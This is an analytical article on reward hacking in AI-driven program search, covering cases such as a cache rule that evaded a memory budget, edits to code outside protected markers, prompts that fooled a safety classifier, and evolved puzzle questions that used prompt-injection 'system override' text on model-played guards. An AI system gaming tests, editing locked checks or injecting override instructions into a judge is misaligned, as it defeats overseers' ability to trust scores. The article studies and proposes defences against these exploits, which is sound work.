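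Two automatic checks screened the evolved verifiers for errors. Each verifier had to give correct answers on a varied set of artificial problems, and a separate language model had to judge its code correct. Either check alone let some incorrect verifiers through, but human inspection found the two together sufficient. For larger problems, brute force was too slow to supply the correct answers, so earlier evolved verifiers supplied them. This risks making a mistake in one verifier the standard for the next.

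Nagda and colleagues rechecked the final gadgets by going through every colouring, so the theorems don't depend on these safeguards. A faulty evolved verifier could have wasted search time or hidden a better gadget, but it couldn't have led to a false theorem.

### Claims about infinitely many cases

*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) describes a search with infinitely many cases to check, so a computer could not test each one the way it can test every colouring of one gadget.

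Curves and surfaces can have singular points, for example where a curve crosses itself. Geometers try to remove them through repeated "blow-ups", which pull apart the branches that meet there. To prove that the process ends, they use a ranking function, which gives each stage a value that keeps falling but can't fall forever. Such functions exist for ordinary number systems, but nobody has found a general one for positive characteristic, meaning number systems in which adding 1 to itself some prime number of times gives 0.

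Bérczi built a simplified simulator of the process and used AlphaEvolve to evolve ranking functions from 26 numerical features of each stage. The evaluator followed each test case for up to 30 steps. In the main runs, it counted a violation whenever the best value so far did not improve within five steps.

In the first few runs, candidates used time-dependent signals in the simulator's state, such as the number of components that blow-ups had added so far, as a step counter. A function that returns 100 minus the number of steps taken decreases at every step of a 30-step test, even if the real process never ends.

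Bérczi restricted the inputs to features of the current stage and made the evaluator run each function twice on the same input, rejecting it if the outputs differed. The repeated run detects hidden memory and random numbers, but not a counter supplied as an input. The final functions still use a total that can grow as blow-ups accumulate, which differs only subtly from a counter. Bérczi justifies this by arguing that genuine resolution algorithms also keep this record of past blow-ups.

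Other perfect scores came from a weak set of tests. One evolved function, whose value was a list of five whole numbers, had no violations on 71 test cases. GPT-5.2 Pro then found a counterexample:

z³ + x¹² + y⁶ + w⁹y⁴ + x⁹y⁸w¹⁰

The evaluator compares the lists like words in a dictionary, so a later number counts only if all the earlier ones are tied. On this example, the value fell to (3, 915, 522, 5000, 220) and then did not improve for five steps. One of those steps gave (3, 999, 511, 4770, 210), which counts as higher because the second number rose, even though the last three fell.

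This was overfitting rather than an exploit, since the evaluator correctly applied its rule to the cases it had. Bérczi expanded the test set to 100 cases, including the counterexample. After about four more hours, AlphaEvolve found a function with no violations on any of them. The new score is stronger evidence because the tests are harder, but Bérczi presents the general claim only as a conjecture.

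A proof can cover all the cases at once. Georgiev and colleagues obtained proofs for some of their results on Kakeya sets, which contain a complete line in every direction. They worked in grids of p × p × p points, where p is a prime and lines wrap around at the edges, and aimed to use as few points as possible. AlphaEvolve wrote programs that built such sets for many values of p. One construction needs at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points if p leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, that is at most 53 of the 125 points.

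Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived formulas for the sizes of the sets and wrote proofs. The researchers compared the formulas with the actual sizes for several primes, which made an error unlikely but couldn't rule it out. In one case, another Google system, AlphaProof, then translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes, so the researchers checked the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions. In 2025, their method could produce a formal proof only if the argument was fairly simple and Lean's library already contained the mathematics it needed.

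### Errors that a correct check can miss

Checking a finished object from scratch makes it irrelevant whether the search used an exploit to find it, provided the check tests the right condition. In the cap set problem, lines wrap around the edges of the grid, so the points (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1) are in a line, although they form a triangle on ordinary graph paper. A checker based on ordinary geometry would accept all three, and using exact rational arithmetic would not catch the error. Testing the checker on small cases with known answers is a better safeguard. On a 3 × 3 grid, the largest cap set has 4 points, but the faulty checker would accept a set of 6.

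Bérczi had to correct a mistake of this kind. One feature was supposed to test only an equation's lowest-degree terms, but an early version tested all of them. Language models had written much of the evaluation code, which Bérczi then repeatedly checked and edited. The simulator is also deliberately simplified and ignores most of the coefficients in each equation, so even a formal proof that a ranking function works in the simulator wouldn't show that it works for real singularities.

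Errors can also occur in the argument that connects an object to a theorem. The new bound on ω depends on Alman and colleagues' theorem as well as on the 7 million parameters. Nagda and colleagues thank the computer scientist Uri Feige for finding an error in an earlier version of one of their proofs. The error was in the part of the paper that proves upper bounds by conventional mathematics, which the brute-force check of the gadgets didn't cover.

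Checking the object also cannot establish that the result is new. Nagda and colleagues point out that researchers have announced some results in AI-assisted mathematics without knowing they were already in the literature.

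## What went wrong when program search was applied to machine-learning code?

A mathematical problem usually states in full what counts as a solution, but researchers often take some requirements of machine-learning code for granted and leave them out of the evaluator, such as a memory limit or a ban on training with the test data. In two of the three projects described here, program search produced code that broke a requirement the evaluator didn't check. In the third, the evaluator overrides the settings that candidates would be most likely to abuse.

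### A cache rule that discarded nothing

When a language model reads a text, it stores numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) so that it can refer back to that token later. This store is called the key-value cache, and it grows with the text. In one common configuration, the cache for a text of 8,192 tokens takes up about 4 GB. An eviction rule chooses which tokens to drop from the cache to save memory.

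In August 2026, a research team described using OpenEvolve to search for better eviction rules. Their evaluator ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on samples from RULER, a benchmark of 13 tasks that mostly involve finding information in a long text. The score was the model's accuracy after eviction. During the search, each rule was supposed to drop 83% of the tokens, and the team tested the best ones at 88%.

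Two of four runs produced programs that scored 95.6 in the final test, while the model scored 95.7 with no eviction. The team's own best rule reached 95.6 only when it dropped just a quarter of the tokens. The programs' scores were suspiciously high, so the team checked which tokens the programs had kept and found that they had evicted none.

The cause was a missing slice at the end of one line:

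```
# Seed program
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]

# Evolved program
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)
```

The function argpartition rearranges the token positions so that the positions of the k highest-scoring tokens come last, and the slice [-k:] takes those k. Suppose five tokens, numbered 0 to 4, have scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2, and k is 2. argpartition might return 0, 4, 2, 3, 1. The seed program keeps tokens 3 and 1, and the evolved program keeps all five.

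The evaluator never compared the length of this list with the memory budget. A model with its full memory answers more accurately, so a program that exceeded the budget outscored the ones that stayed within it. The edit may have been accidental, since it deleted only five characters.

The team added an assertion, a line of code that stops the evaluation if a condition is false. It requires the number of kept tokens to equal the budget. Further checks require the positions to be distinct and to lie within the text. A program that fails is recorded as invalid, not as a poor performer. The team then restored the slice in both programs and tested them again, with these results at 88% eviction:

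| Rule | First reported score | Score with the budget enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Team's best rule | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| AdaSnapKV, an existing method | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| ChunkKV, an existing method | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| First evolved program | 95.6 | 68.2 |
| Second evolved program | 95.6 | 27.0 |

The corrected scores may understate what the two searches could have found. Once a program keeps every token, its formula for ranking tokens no longer affects the score, so selection can't improve the formula. A new search with the assertion in place would be a fairer test.

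A held-out test would not have exposed this exploit, because keeping every token helps on any text. The search used at most a tenth of RULER, and the false score persisted on the full benchmark.

The team's best rule came from a separate run and stayed within the budget, but the search contributed little to it. The researchers had already worked out the formula from the literature and earlier failed runs, and the search added about 0.2 points by adjusting the formula's weights.

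### An edit outside the markers

For later runs, the team narrowed the editable code to the formula that ranks tokens. OpenEvolve, like AlphaEvolve, uses the comments EVOLVE-BLOCK-START and EVOLVE-BLOCK-END to mark the code that may change. The function that selects the top tokens was now outside these markers and was marked as protected by a comment in the seed program.

The longest run took about three weeks and 1,500 iterations. At iteration 1,073, its best program ranked tokens by the same three measurements as the team's best rule. At 83% eviction, the program scored 90.7, compared with 91.2 for the rule. By iteration 1,264, a program scoring 95.6 had replaced it. In that program, the supposedly locked function was missing the same slice. The new assertion presumably wasn't active during the run, because it would have rejected this program.

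OpenEvolve allowed this because its default prompt doesn't mention the markers, and its apply_diff function, which applies the model's edits, didn't check whether the passage it replaced was between them.

Besides the damage to the selection function, an edit on one island cut a data structure outside the markers from 22 fields to 5. The team used a model of about 35 billion parameters with its reasoning mode switched off, and thinks a reasoning model would be more likely to respect the markers.

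The proposed fix, about ten lines of code, makes apply_diff reject any edit outside the markers, a check that ShinkaEvolve already has. The team also wants the prompt to explain the rule. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends checking that the code outside the markers is unchanged.

Other users of OpenEvolve also rely on the markers. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) describes a project that kept its data loading and metrics outside them and says this made it safe to evolve the algorithm, but that is true only if the software enforces the markers.

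The exploit also wasted search time. Its score was so close to the model's ceiling that no valid program was likely to beat it in the last 236 iterations. The team discarded the final result and reported the program from iteration 1,073. Two parallel runs had stalled, so this finding comes from a single run.

### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind wants to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Having a second language model read every request is expensive, so it also uses probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes and to improve the instructions for an attacker model, which disguises harmful requests so that the researchers can test their defences.

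In early runs, AlphaEvolve sometimes hacked the reward by finding instructions that made the attacker model produce extremely long requests, which crashed the servers running the target model. The evaluator counted a missing response as a successful attack. Kramár and colleagues reduced the problem by counting missing responses as failures instead. The improved instructions eventually raised the attacker's success rate from 20% to 26%.

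The evaluator also had to exclude rewrites that removed the harmful content, since a harmless request can easily get past a defence. An attack therefore counts only if a language model judges the answer to be at least as harmful as the one that a version of Gemini without safety training gives to the original request.

AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 probe designs, starting from an attention probe, which takes a weighted average over the tokens in a prompt. The search minimised the largest of several weighted error rates. False alarms on ordinary requests had a weight of 200 and missed attacks had a weight of 4, so a false-alarm rate of 0.5% counted as much as missing 25% of attacks.

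Kramár and colleagues report no exploit in this search, but the designs improved less on the test data than their search scores suggested. One reason was noise, because a probe's error rate depends partly on its random starting weights. The researchers believe a large early gain came from lucky starting weights, so they trained each design several times. They also simulated a simplified search to decide whether reducing the noise further was worth the extra computation.

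The search score also left out known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting harmful requests past a model's defences. The final tests included them:

| Error rate | Attention probe | Early evolved probe | Final evolved probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 87.9% | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Missed jailbreaks | 2.4% | 42.3% | 11.3% |
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
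| Overall weighted error | 3.53% | 2.87% | 2.53% |

Both evolved probes were much better than the original at finding attacks in long prompts, which the search rewarded, but worse at detecting jailbreaks, which was not part of the search score. This wasn't an exploit, but a user who looked only at the score would have missed the decline.

The gain on long prompts is somewhat doubtful because the search score used long-prompt data that the researchers otherwise reserved for testing. They argue that this probably didn't distort the results much, since the final design also did well with another model and other datasets. But on those datasets it only matched the attention probe, and those checks didn't involve training on short texts and then evaluating on long prompts. Better evidence for the gain comes from the researchers' own designs, which look for the strongest signal anywhere in the prompt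 and missed only 2% to 3% of the long attacks. The early evolved probe used much the same idea.

Building a usable environment took a lot of work. The researchers typically began with a small run, compared its results with measurements the search wasn't optimising, and investigated why those measurements lagged behind. They then started a larger run, which often revealed new computing bottlenecks. They say surprising failures were common, and recommend making the environment as robust as possible before relying on a large run.

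### Settings that the evaluator overrides

In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) took more precautions at the start. They built an environment around the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on validation text, text kept out of training. The loss measures how badly the model predicts each token, so lower is better. Since June 2024, contestants had cut the training time from 45 minutes to just under three.

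The environment uses a modified version of OpenEvolve and keeps several parts of the test fixed. A candidate may change any part of the training program, which would otherwise leave many ways to cheat. The right-hand column gives an exploit that each restriction blocks.

| What the environment fixes | What a candidate could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Training data | Train on the validation text |
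| Validation data | Choose text that is easy to predict |
| Length of the validation sequences | Give the model more context for its predictions |
| Loss function | Report a smaller number |
| Attention masks | Let the model see the token it has to predict |

The environment injects its own data, sequence length and loss function when the program runs. If a candidate sets a different sequence length, the injected value replaces it. This is safer than a marker that the software may ignore, because editing the setting doesn't affect the test. It works only if the program still uses the injected value, and it doesn't protect settings that the researchers overlooked.

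Injecting the loss function also rules out real improvements to how the loss is calculated. Jin and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest that a future version could check whether a new loss function is equivalent to the original. They list changes to the core scientific logic as a form of cheating but describe no particular incident, so it is hard to judge how many exploits the injection prevented.

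In a run of about 900 programs with OpenAI's o3, the best one finished in 172.68 seconds, compared with a record of 175.2. Its main change was to store large weight matrices as 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. Lower precision was the most disputed exploit in GPU kernels, but it is easier to defend here because the contest limits the final loss, which will rise if rounding harms the model.

The gain is only 1.4%, and the program's loss was 3.280, right at the limit. Part of the gain may be luck, so repeated runs would make the result more convincing. Shorter searches with three other models also beat the record, with times between 173.28 and 174.78 seconds, so luck is less likely to explain the whole gain.

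The score that guided the search was less strict than the contest:

score = average time per training step × final validation loss

A lower score is better. If a candidate cuts the time per step by 10% but raises the loss by 5%, from 3.28 to 3.44, its score improves by 5.5% even though it no longer meets the loss limit. The formula also ignores the number of steps, so a program can improve its score by training for longer. These flaws could send the search in the wrong direction, but they didn't affect the reported record, because Jin and colleagues compared total training times only among programs that met the loss limit.

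### Why the missing checks were easy to overlook

In the cache project, the seed program respected the memory budget, so the evaluator correctly scored the seed and every candidate that left the selection step alone, even though it didn't check the budget. Testing the evaluator on the seed program therefore could not have revealed the missing check. The same is probably true of the attacker model, since a request of normal length would not crash a server.

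*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) describes a similar failure on the circle-packing problem. The first evaluator didn't check whether circles overlapped or crossed the edge of the square, and the search exploited this. The first repair added both checks but allowed an overlap of up to 10⁻⁸, which the search also exploited. The evaluator agreed with a separate, stricter one only after a second repair.

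General precautions can miss this kind of flaw. Google Cloud suggests running a program twice to see if the output changes, looking for implausibly short running times, banning certain functions and testing the winner on held-out data. The first two cache exploits would have passed all of these checks. They would also have passed a comparison of the locked code, because the selection step was still editable in those runs. To detect them, the evaluator had to count the tokens.

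Google Cloud warns that if breaking a requirement only lowers a candidate's score, AlphaEvolve may find candidates whose gains outweigh the penalty. In the cache project, keeping every token scored 11 points more than the best valid rule, so this exploit would still have ranked first after a 10-point penalty.

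## What happens when a language model does the scoring?

Researchers often use a language model to score what ordinary code can't easily judge, such as whether a reply is harmful or which skills a puzzle requires. Unlike the result of an ordinary test, the model's score can change with the wording of text that the candidate wrote or influenced. For example, adding the comment "this function sorts correctly" to a broken sorting function has no effect on a unit test, but it may be enough to get the function past a model judge.

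The judge usually stays the same throughout a run, so a phrase that raises the score once will probably raise it again. The flaw is also hard to repair. Adding one assertion fixed the evaluator in the cache project, but no single line in a language model can be changed to stop it from treating a comment as true. Language models used to detect exploits have the same weakness.

In the first two cases below, a model supplied the score or label that decided what the search kept. In the other two, ordinary code computed the score, but language models played characters that the candidate had to question.

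### Puzzles with false labels

*Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) presents ACES, a system that evolves Python puzzles and aims to make them difficult and varied. Each puzzle is a function f that tests a proposed answer, and a function g solves it if f(g()) returns True. To measure difficulty, a language model writes 50 solutions to each puzzle, and ACES runs them and records the percentage that fail. It discards puzzles that the model never solves.

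ACES relies on a model's judgement for variety. A labelling model picks the skills that each puzzle requires from a list of 20, such as recursion or hashing. A puzzle can have up to five skills, and the archive has a cell for each of the about 21,700 possible combinations. To create new puzzles, ACES picks a combination at random, takes examples from the three nearest occupied cells, and asks a generating model for harder puzzles that need exactly the chosen skills.

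In early experiments, the generator wrote simple, generic puzzles and listed the requested skills in the description, even though the code didn't need them. Dharna and colleagues report that the labeller copied these claims instead of analysing the code. In the run they describe, which started from only three puzzles, most cells filled with irrelevant code under false labels.

The false labels also helped these puzzles spread. A puzzle that shares a common cell with 99 others is the example in roughly 1% of the draws from that cell, while a puzzle alone in a rare cell is the example in every draw from it. The prompt included the examples' descriptions, so it paired simple puzzles with long lists of skills, and the generator produced more of the same.

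Accounts of the repair differ. According to Dharna and colleagues, the labeller afterwards saw only the code. Pourcel and colleagues write in their paper that a separate model call, which was not told the requested skills, wrote a new description, and that the labeller saw this description along with the puzzle and its solution. In both versions, the labeller no longer saw the generator's own description. The paper's version leaves a small gap, because a false comment in the code could end up in the new description.

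The repair added one call to the 50 attempts at a solution that each puzzle already needed, an increase of about 2%. Its effect on accuracy is unknown because Pourcel and colleagues tested only the repaired labeller. On 60 puzzles that they had labelled themselves, 71% of the skills it assigned were correct, and it found 75% of the skills it should have. Even accidental errors can exaggerate variety, since one wrong skill can put an ordinary puzzle in an empty cell.

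Pourcel and colleagues therefore also measured variety without the labeller. They used two other models to convert each puzzle into a list of numbers, and calculated how far apart the lists were on average. ACES still produced more varied puzzles than the methods they compared it with, so the gain in variety was probably real.

The difficulty score is harder to manipulate, but Pourcel and colleagues describe one possible exploit, which they never observed. A puzzle could ignore the answer and return True at random with a probability of 1 in 50. It would have a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, and if it succeeded, it would usually count as one of the hardest puzzles in the archive.

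### Attacks that fooled the safety classifier

*Rainbow Teaming*, by Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), describes a search for prompts that make a language model give harmful replies, so that developers can fix its weaknesses. The search evolves prompts instead of programs, but uses the same loop. Its archive has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten kinds of harm and ten styles of attack, and each cell holds the most effective prompt found so far.

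The first version scored each prompt by a safety classifier's estimate of the probability that the target model's reply was unsafe. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the search produced text so unusual that it fooled the classifier as well as the target. The classifier began to mark safe replies as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that didn't work.

The researchers replaced the score with a comparison. A judge model reads the target's replies to the new prompt and to the prompt already in the cell, and picks the more harmful reply. It compares them four times, twice in each order, because language models sometimes favour whichever reply comes first. The judge never sees the prompts, so an attack can influence it only through the target's reply.

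In a later experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues compared this method with one that used the score from Llama Guard, a safety classifier. The score-based search did better according to Llama Guard but worse according to GPT-4, which neither search had used, as one would expect if the search had exploited Llama Guard. Its archive also nearly stopped changing once the scores reached the maximum of 1, a limit that comparisons don't have.

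The experiment doesn't prove that comparing is safer than scoring, because the judge was also a different model from the classifier. A search could still learn to produce replies that the judge rates as worse than they are.

The comparison method needs more computation. Four of the seven model calls in each round go to the judge. It also gives less information, because one reply wins even if both are harmless. To find out how many attacks work, the researchers still need a classifier. They checked two of them against human judgements on 100 replies:

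| Evaluator | Replies judged unsafe | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 70% | 83% (with each other) |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 81% |
| Llama Guard | 77% | 78% |

Both classifiers seem almost as reliable as a person on these figures, but a classifier can do well on a sample like this and still fail on prompts that a search has selected because they fool it. The sample was also small, and the four human judges co-wrote the paper.

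A separate experiment on cyberattacks shows how large the error can be. Two language models classified replies as malicious or not, and the search filled every cell with attacks they counted as successful. Human experts checked the results for four target models and found success rates of 80% to 94%.

### An oracle that gave away the answer

Georgiev and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on two games in which the evolved program could itself call language models. In the first, the program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. A correct guess earned 1,000 units of play money, and the game ended after five wrong guesses. The program could buy three kinds of help:

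- the function's value at one point, for 1 unit
- an answer from an "oracle", a language model that knew the function but had instructions to answer only simple questions and never reveal it completely, for 10 units
- an answer from a second language model that didn't know the function but could write code to search for it, also for 10 units.

Early programs played as intended. They asked the oracle whether the function was periodic or a polynomial, then passed the answers and some values to the second model, which wrote a search program.

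Testing each candidate on about 100 hidden functions took hundreds of calls to the oracle, so the researchers could afford only a very cheap model as the oracle. Eventually, AlphaEvolve found ways of phrasing a question that sometimes made the oracle include the formula in its reply. In one example, the oracle began by explaining how to decide whether "the function 1/(x+6)" was periodic. After that, the ranking of the best programs depended on how quickly they got the oracle to reveal the function.

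The researchers then limited the oracle to "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This stopped the leak but made the oracle much less informative. It also meant that a reply such as "it is not periodic" would wrongly count as "yes". The cheap model often gave wrong answers anyway, especially about complicated functions. The evolved programs still did better than ones that could not call a language model, but they were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

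A limit of one word per answer slows a leak but doesn't prevent it. A program could still ask about the formula one character at a time. With an alphabet of 32 characters, five yes-or-no questions identify each character, so the seven characters of 1/(x+6) would take 35 questions. The total penalty would be 350 units, well below the reward of 1,000. Georgiev and colleagues don't report any program that did this, and the oracle's mistakes would have made it difficult. If 5% of its answers were wrong, all 35 would be right only 17% of the time.

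### Guards that misread the question

The second game was a logic puzzle. Three doors hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110, and each door has a guard. One guard is an angel, who always tells the truth, and another is a devil, who always lies. The third, the gatekeeper, tells the truth only when the question is about the prize behind Door A. The player doesn't know which guard is which, and may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door.

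A perfect strategy always finds the $110 with at most two questions. The player asks any guard, "If I asked you whether the $110 is behind Door A, would you say yes?" If it is, the angel says yes. The devil would say no to the direct question, so he lies about that and also says yes. The gatekeeper tells the truth about Door A, so he says yes too. If the answer is no, the player asks the same question about Door B. The gatekeeper lies about Door B, but his two lies cancel out, as the devil's do.

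AlphaEvolve found a perfect strategy of this kind within minutes. The evaluator tested each program on all 36 arrangements of guards and doors, with cheap language models playing the guards. The strategy should have earned $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the models often misread the nested question. Opening a door at random earns $70 on average, so these mistakes removed about two-thirds of the strategy's advantage over guessing.

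The search then began changing the question's wording. In notes written during the run, the model correctly identified the guards' reading of the question as the problem. At first, the new versions only made the question clearer. Later, the model proposed a "prompt injection" (text that overrides a language model's instructions) in a note, and the questions began to include instructions for the guards to abandon their roles. The last column below follows from the rules of the puzzle.

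| Question | Average earnings | Would it work if the guards followed their rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Original nested question | $83 | Yes |
| Nested question, reworded | $93 | Yes |
| Nested question, with a request to listen carefully | $94 | Yes |
| Direct question, presented as an "objective fact-check" | $96 | No |
| Direct question, to be answered as if the guard were the angel | $98 | No |
| Direct question, after a claim that a system error requires the truth | $103 | No |
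| Direct question, after a "critical system override" that suspends the guard's personality | $110 | No |

The small differences in the middle of the table may be due to chance, because a single arrangement can change the average by about $3. The rise from $83 to $110 is too large to be due to chance. The final program got a perfect score, but it no longer solved the puzzle.

### Fair adaptation or exploit?

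One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the candidate would still do well if the model made no mistakes. The early rewordings in the logic puzzle pass this test. They kept the correct strategy, and the clearer questions raised its score from $83, which was too low, to something closer to its real merit. This was a reasonable response to a poor evaluator, though the wording may have suited that particular model and might not help with another.

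The override fails the test because guards that followed their rules would ignore it, leaving only the direct question. A player who asked one guard directly about Door A, and then about Door B if the answer was no, would average about $77. The override is therefore an exploit, even though it scored the same $110 that the honest strategy should have scored.

The false skill labels and the prompts that fooled the safety classifier are also exploits. A correct labeller would have put the simple puzzles in the right cells. Rainbow Teaming was meant to find prompts that fooled the target model, not the classifier, and a correct classifier would have given low scores to prompts that got safe replies.

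The programs also exploited the function game, though this is less obvious because they did identify the functions, and the code that checked their guesses was correct. But an oracle that followed its instructions would never have revealed the formula, so the programs earned a reward for getting around a rule rather than for working out the function.

Georgiev and colleagues report no fix for the logic puzzle. A stronger model would probably misread fewer questions, but it would also cost more, since each program needs 72 calls. Another option is to use the language model only to translate each question into formal logic and have ordinary code apply the guard's rule. An "override" could then no longer suspend the guard's personality, because the code wouldn't have one. The translation could still be wrong, and the evaluator would have to reject questions that it couldn't translate.

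## How often are reported gains exploits, and does longer search make it worse?

Published exploit rates range from under 1% to 74%, mainly because researchers count different things. The highest rates include every gain that disappears in a harder test, whatever the reason, and the lowest include only exploits that got past several earlier checks. Longer search gives a run more chances to find a flaw and more time to build on it. It is less certain whether exploits also make up a larger share of the gains as search continues.

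### The workshop study

The 74% figure comes from *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), a workshop paper by four Weco AI researchers at the ICLR machine-learning conference. They repeated the figure in *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a later paper about a larger benchmark.

Zhao and colleagues let a search agent see one score and kept a second, more realistic score hidden. They used two sets of tasks:

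- **KernelBench:** 43 GPU kernels, including activation functions, normalisation and attention. The agent saw how fast each kernel ran on its own. The hidden test put the kernel into a program that trains a whole neural network and measured how much faster the training became.
- **ALE-Bench:** ten optimisation problems from programming contests, such as scheduling and packing. The agent saw its score on a few test cases, and the hidden score covered the full set.

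Each run lasted 100 steps. At each step the agent edited a program, ran the visible test and used the scores to decide what to edit next. The researchers tried three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) in five set-ups, with three runs per task, for a total of about 2,400 runs. One set-up was plain search, and the other four also asked the model to look for reward hacking in its own work.

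A run counted as reward hacking if it improved the visible score but not the hidden one. This happened in 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the share of KernelBench tasks with a visible gain to the share with a real one. The difference grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. The abstract calls this difference the percentage of reward hacking, but subtracting one success rate from another measures something slightly different, which may be why the figure at 100 steps is lower than 73.8%.

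### Asking the model to check itself

In the self-checks, which Zhao and colleagues call retrospection, the model read the history of the search, including the edits and scores, and judged whether the search was exploiting the test. If it thought so, its warning went into later prompts. The visible score stayed the same. Three set-ups ran the check at random after 10%, 15% or 20% of steps, and a fourth ran it whenever the visible score reached a new high. These are the reward hacking rates, averaged over the three models:

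| Self-check | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new high | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Some of the 17-point drop from checking after 15% of steps may be chance, because it is hard to see why that would help when checking after 10% or 20% does not. Checking after each new high score makes more sense, because an exploit is most likely to have appeared then. This lowered the KernelBench rate by 19 points but raised the ALE-Bench rate by 21. The ALE-Bench figures are rough because they come from only ten problems.

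In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) got similarly mixed results when they simply told GPT-5-mini not to cheat. In the set-up with the most violations, attempts that only called PyTorch's own operations fell from 345 to 51, but other exploits rose from 50 to 95.

### What the definition counts

The workshop study's definition needs only two scores per run, so researchers can apply it to thousands of runs without reading any code. However, the scores don't show why a gain disappeared. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that on ALE-Bench the definition measures overfitting to the visible test cases.

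On KernelBench, the definition covers a wider mix of kernels. Some change a global precision setting, which is close to an exploit. Others lack a backward pass, so they can't be used for training. Zhao and colleagues list disabled gradients among the exploits, but KernelBench's test runs only the forward pass, so a kernel can meet all the visible task's requirements and still fail the hidden test.

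A sound kernel can also count as reward hacking if its effect is too small to measure. Suppose an activation function takes up 2% of training time and a new kernel runs it 10% faster. Training as a whole is then about 0.2% faster. If measurements of training speed vary by 1%, the hidden test will show no gain more than 40% of the time.

SpecBench also suggests that exploits account for only a small part of such gaps. It has 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires. When Zhao and colleagues sorted the resulting programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare. A more typical failure was a database whose commands worked separately but not together. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

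Zhao and colleagues found a gap even in a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under constant human supervision and with a different set of tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones, mostly because it accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected. They call this reward hacking too, since the tests used to develop the compiler contained only valid programs. It seems fairer to call the compiler incomplete, since it worked and nobody had tested it on invalid code.

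### How large a gain can noise produce?

Timing noise alone can produce a visible gain, and this false gain grows with the length of the search even if no program is faster than the others. The largest of 1,000 normally distributed timing errors averages 3.24 standard deviations, so if the standard deviation is 5%, the best of 1,000 equally fast programs will look about 16% faster than it is. With 100 programs the false gain is about 13%, and with 10 it is about 8%.

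If timing errors are independent, averaging 100 timings of each program cuts the error to a tenth and the false gain from 16% to 1.6%. Averaging doesn't help if the GPU was cool during all of one program's timings. Timing the winner again later removes the bias, because the new timing wasn't used to choose the winner.

This matters for the workshop study because any visible speedup above 1 counts as a gain. If every kernel in a run is as fast as PyTorch, at least one of 100 noisy timings will almost certainly show a speedup above 1, and the hidden score will be at or below 1 about half the time. Unless the researchers timed the winning kernel again, a run with no real speedup had roughly even odds of counting as reward hacking.

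### Does the share of false gains grow?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a search finds most legitimate gains early and then increasingly finds exploits. This is plausible, but the rise from 26.4 to 57.8 points may have a simpler explanation. A run can't count as reward hacking until it has a visible gain, and more runs have one after 100 steps than after 10.

Suppose two-thirds of visible speedups disappear in training, however long the search has run. If 40% of tasks have a visible speedup after 10 steps and 87% after 100, the gap between visible and real success grows from 27 to 58 percentage points, even though the share of gains that are false hasn't changed. These figures nearly match the study's. The percentage of visible gains that fail the hidden test at each step would be a better measure.

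SpecBench avoids part of this problem because almost every agent soon passes nearly all the visible tests. More steps didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test results, and for some agents it widened later in the run. The largest gaps also tended to be on longer programs, growing by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code length, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

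One SpecBench run shows how a longer search can replace a real program with an exploit. The agent had to write a C compiler, and it first wrote a genuine one of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another program in the same search recognised the visible test programs and returned stored output for each, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected this second program as its result, so stopping earlier would have produced a better compiler.

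Adding visible tests had mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues let the agent see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler.

By contrast, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, found less reward hacking in agents from later in the search. Their system spent eight days rewriting the code of a research agent and kept the versions that scored best on data the agent never saw. They then gave three of these agents KernelBench tasks and tested the kernels in training programs, much as in the workshop study. The reward hacking rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% for the version from step 47 and 32% for the one from step 85.

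The rate fell from 21 to 12 of the 38 combinations of kernel and training program tested. That drop is only about twice its standard error, so chance could explain part of it. Each agent also had the same number of steps on each kernel. The result therefore doesn't contradict the workshop study, but it suggests that a long search doesn't necessarily encourage exploits if it selects on hidden scores.

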